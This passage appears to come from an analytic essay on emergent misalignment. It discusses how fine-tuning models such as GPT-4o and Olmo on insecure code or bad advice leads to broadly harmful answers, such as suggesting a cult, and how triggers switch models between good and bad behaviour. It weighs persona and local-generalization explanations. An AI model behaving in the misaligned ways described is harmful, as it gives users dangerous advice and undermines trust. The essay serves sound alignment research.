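The evidence is against emergent misalignment being a complete value flip. A complete flip should make the model give harmful answers consistently, including to questions unlike its training data. GPT-4o misbehaved in about a fifth of its answers to selected questions, and misalignment weakens with distance from the training data. Similarly, Puri and Prakash's reward model reversed its judgment of advice but not of open-ended questions. The word "flip" is more accurate close to the training data. If a model used to give careful advice and now fluently gives harmful advice in most of its answers, that behavior has been reversed.

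According to the persona explanation, fine-tuning makes the model act like a different kind of character. This explains the classroom control well, since a teacher who demonstrates insecure code isn't malicious, and also the quick recovery, since the helpful character is still available. Li and colleagues object that a model instructed to be evil shows no consistent relation between evil and distance. The average correlation for such models was −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. But the correlation varied widely between models. For Olmo, it was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning. The objection also works only against a persona that is always active, and a model could have learned to play a character mainly in situations that resemble its training.

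It is less clear that the character is evil. The direction for bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the direction for liking out-of-tune recorder solos, and the exact opposite of human values should have little to do with music. The shared direction may represent something broader, such as giving answers that most people would reject.

Local generalization explains where misbehavior appears but not what form it takes. Distance can predict that a question about ruling the world will be affected, but it can't explain why the model's answer involves starting a cult rather than just poor economic policy. To give that answer, the model must already connect bad advice or insecure code with a wider range of bad conduct, whether through a persona or neighboring features. The explanations are therefore compatible, and most of the remaining disagreement is about how general this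 connection is.

Some people find emergent misalignment encouraging because good behaviors may generalize as bad ones do, so that training an AI to be good in one respect could make it good in others. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, accept this as minor good news, since it could make relatively weak AIs more useful than they had expected. They don't think it helps much with superintelligence, partly for the reasons given earlier about an AI's concept of goodness. They add that if one light round of tuning makes a model sound virtuous and another makes it sound vicious, both are masks, and what matters is the machinery that chooses between them.

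The experiments with triggers and appended tokens support this last point, since the fine-tuned models switched between good and bad behavior for reasons unrelated to ethics. The realignment results give somewhat more reason for hope than Yudkowsky and Soares allow, because good behavior spread from a single task to nearly everything tested. But stronger links between good behaviors also mean that a single bad round of training could reverse more of them.
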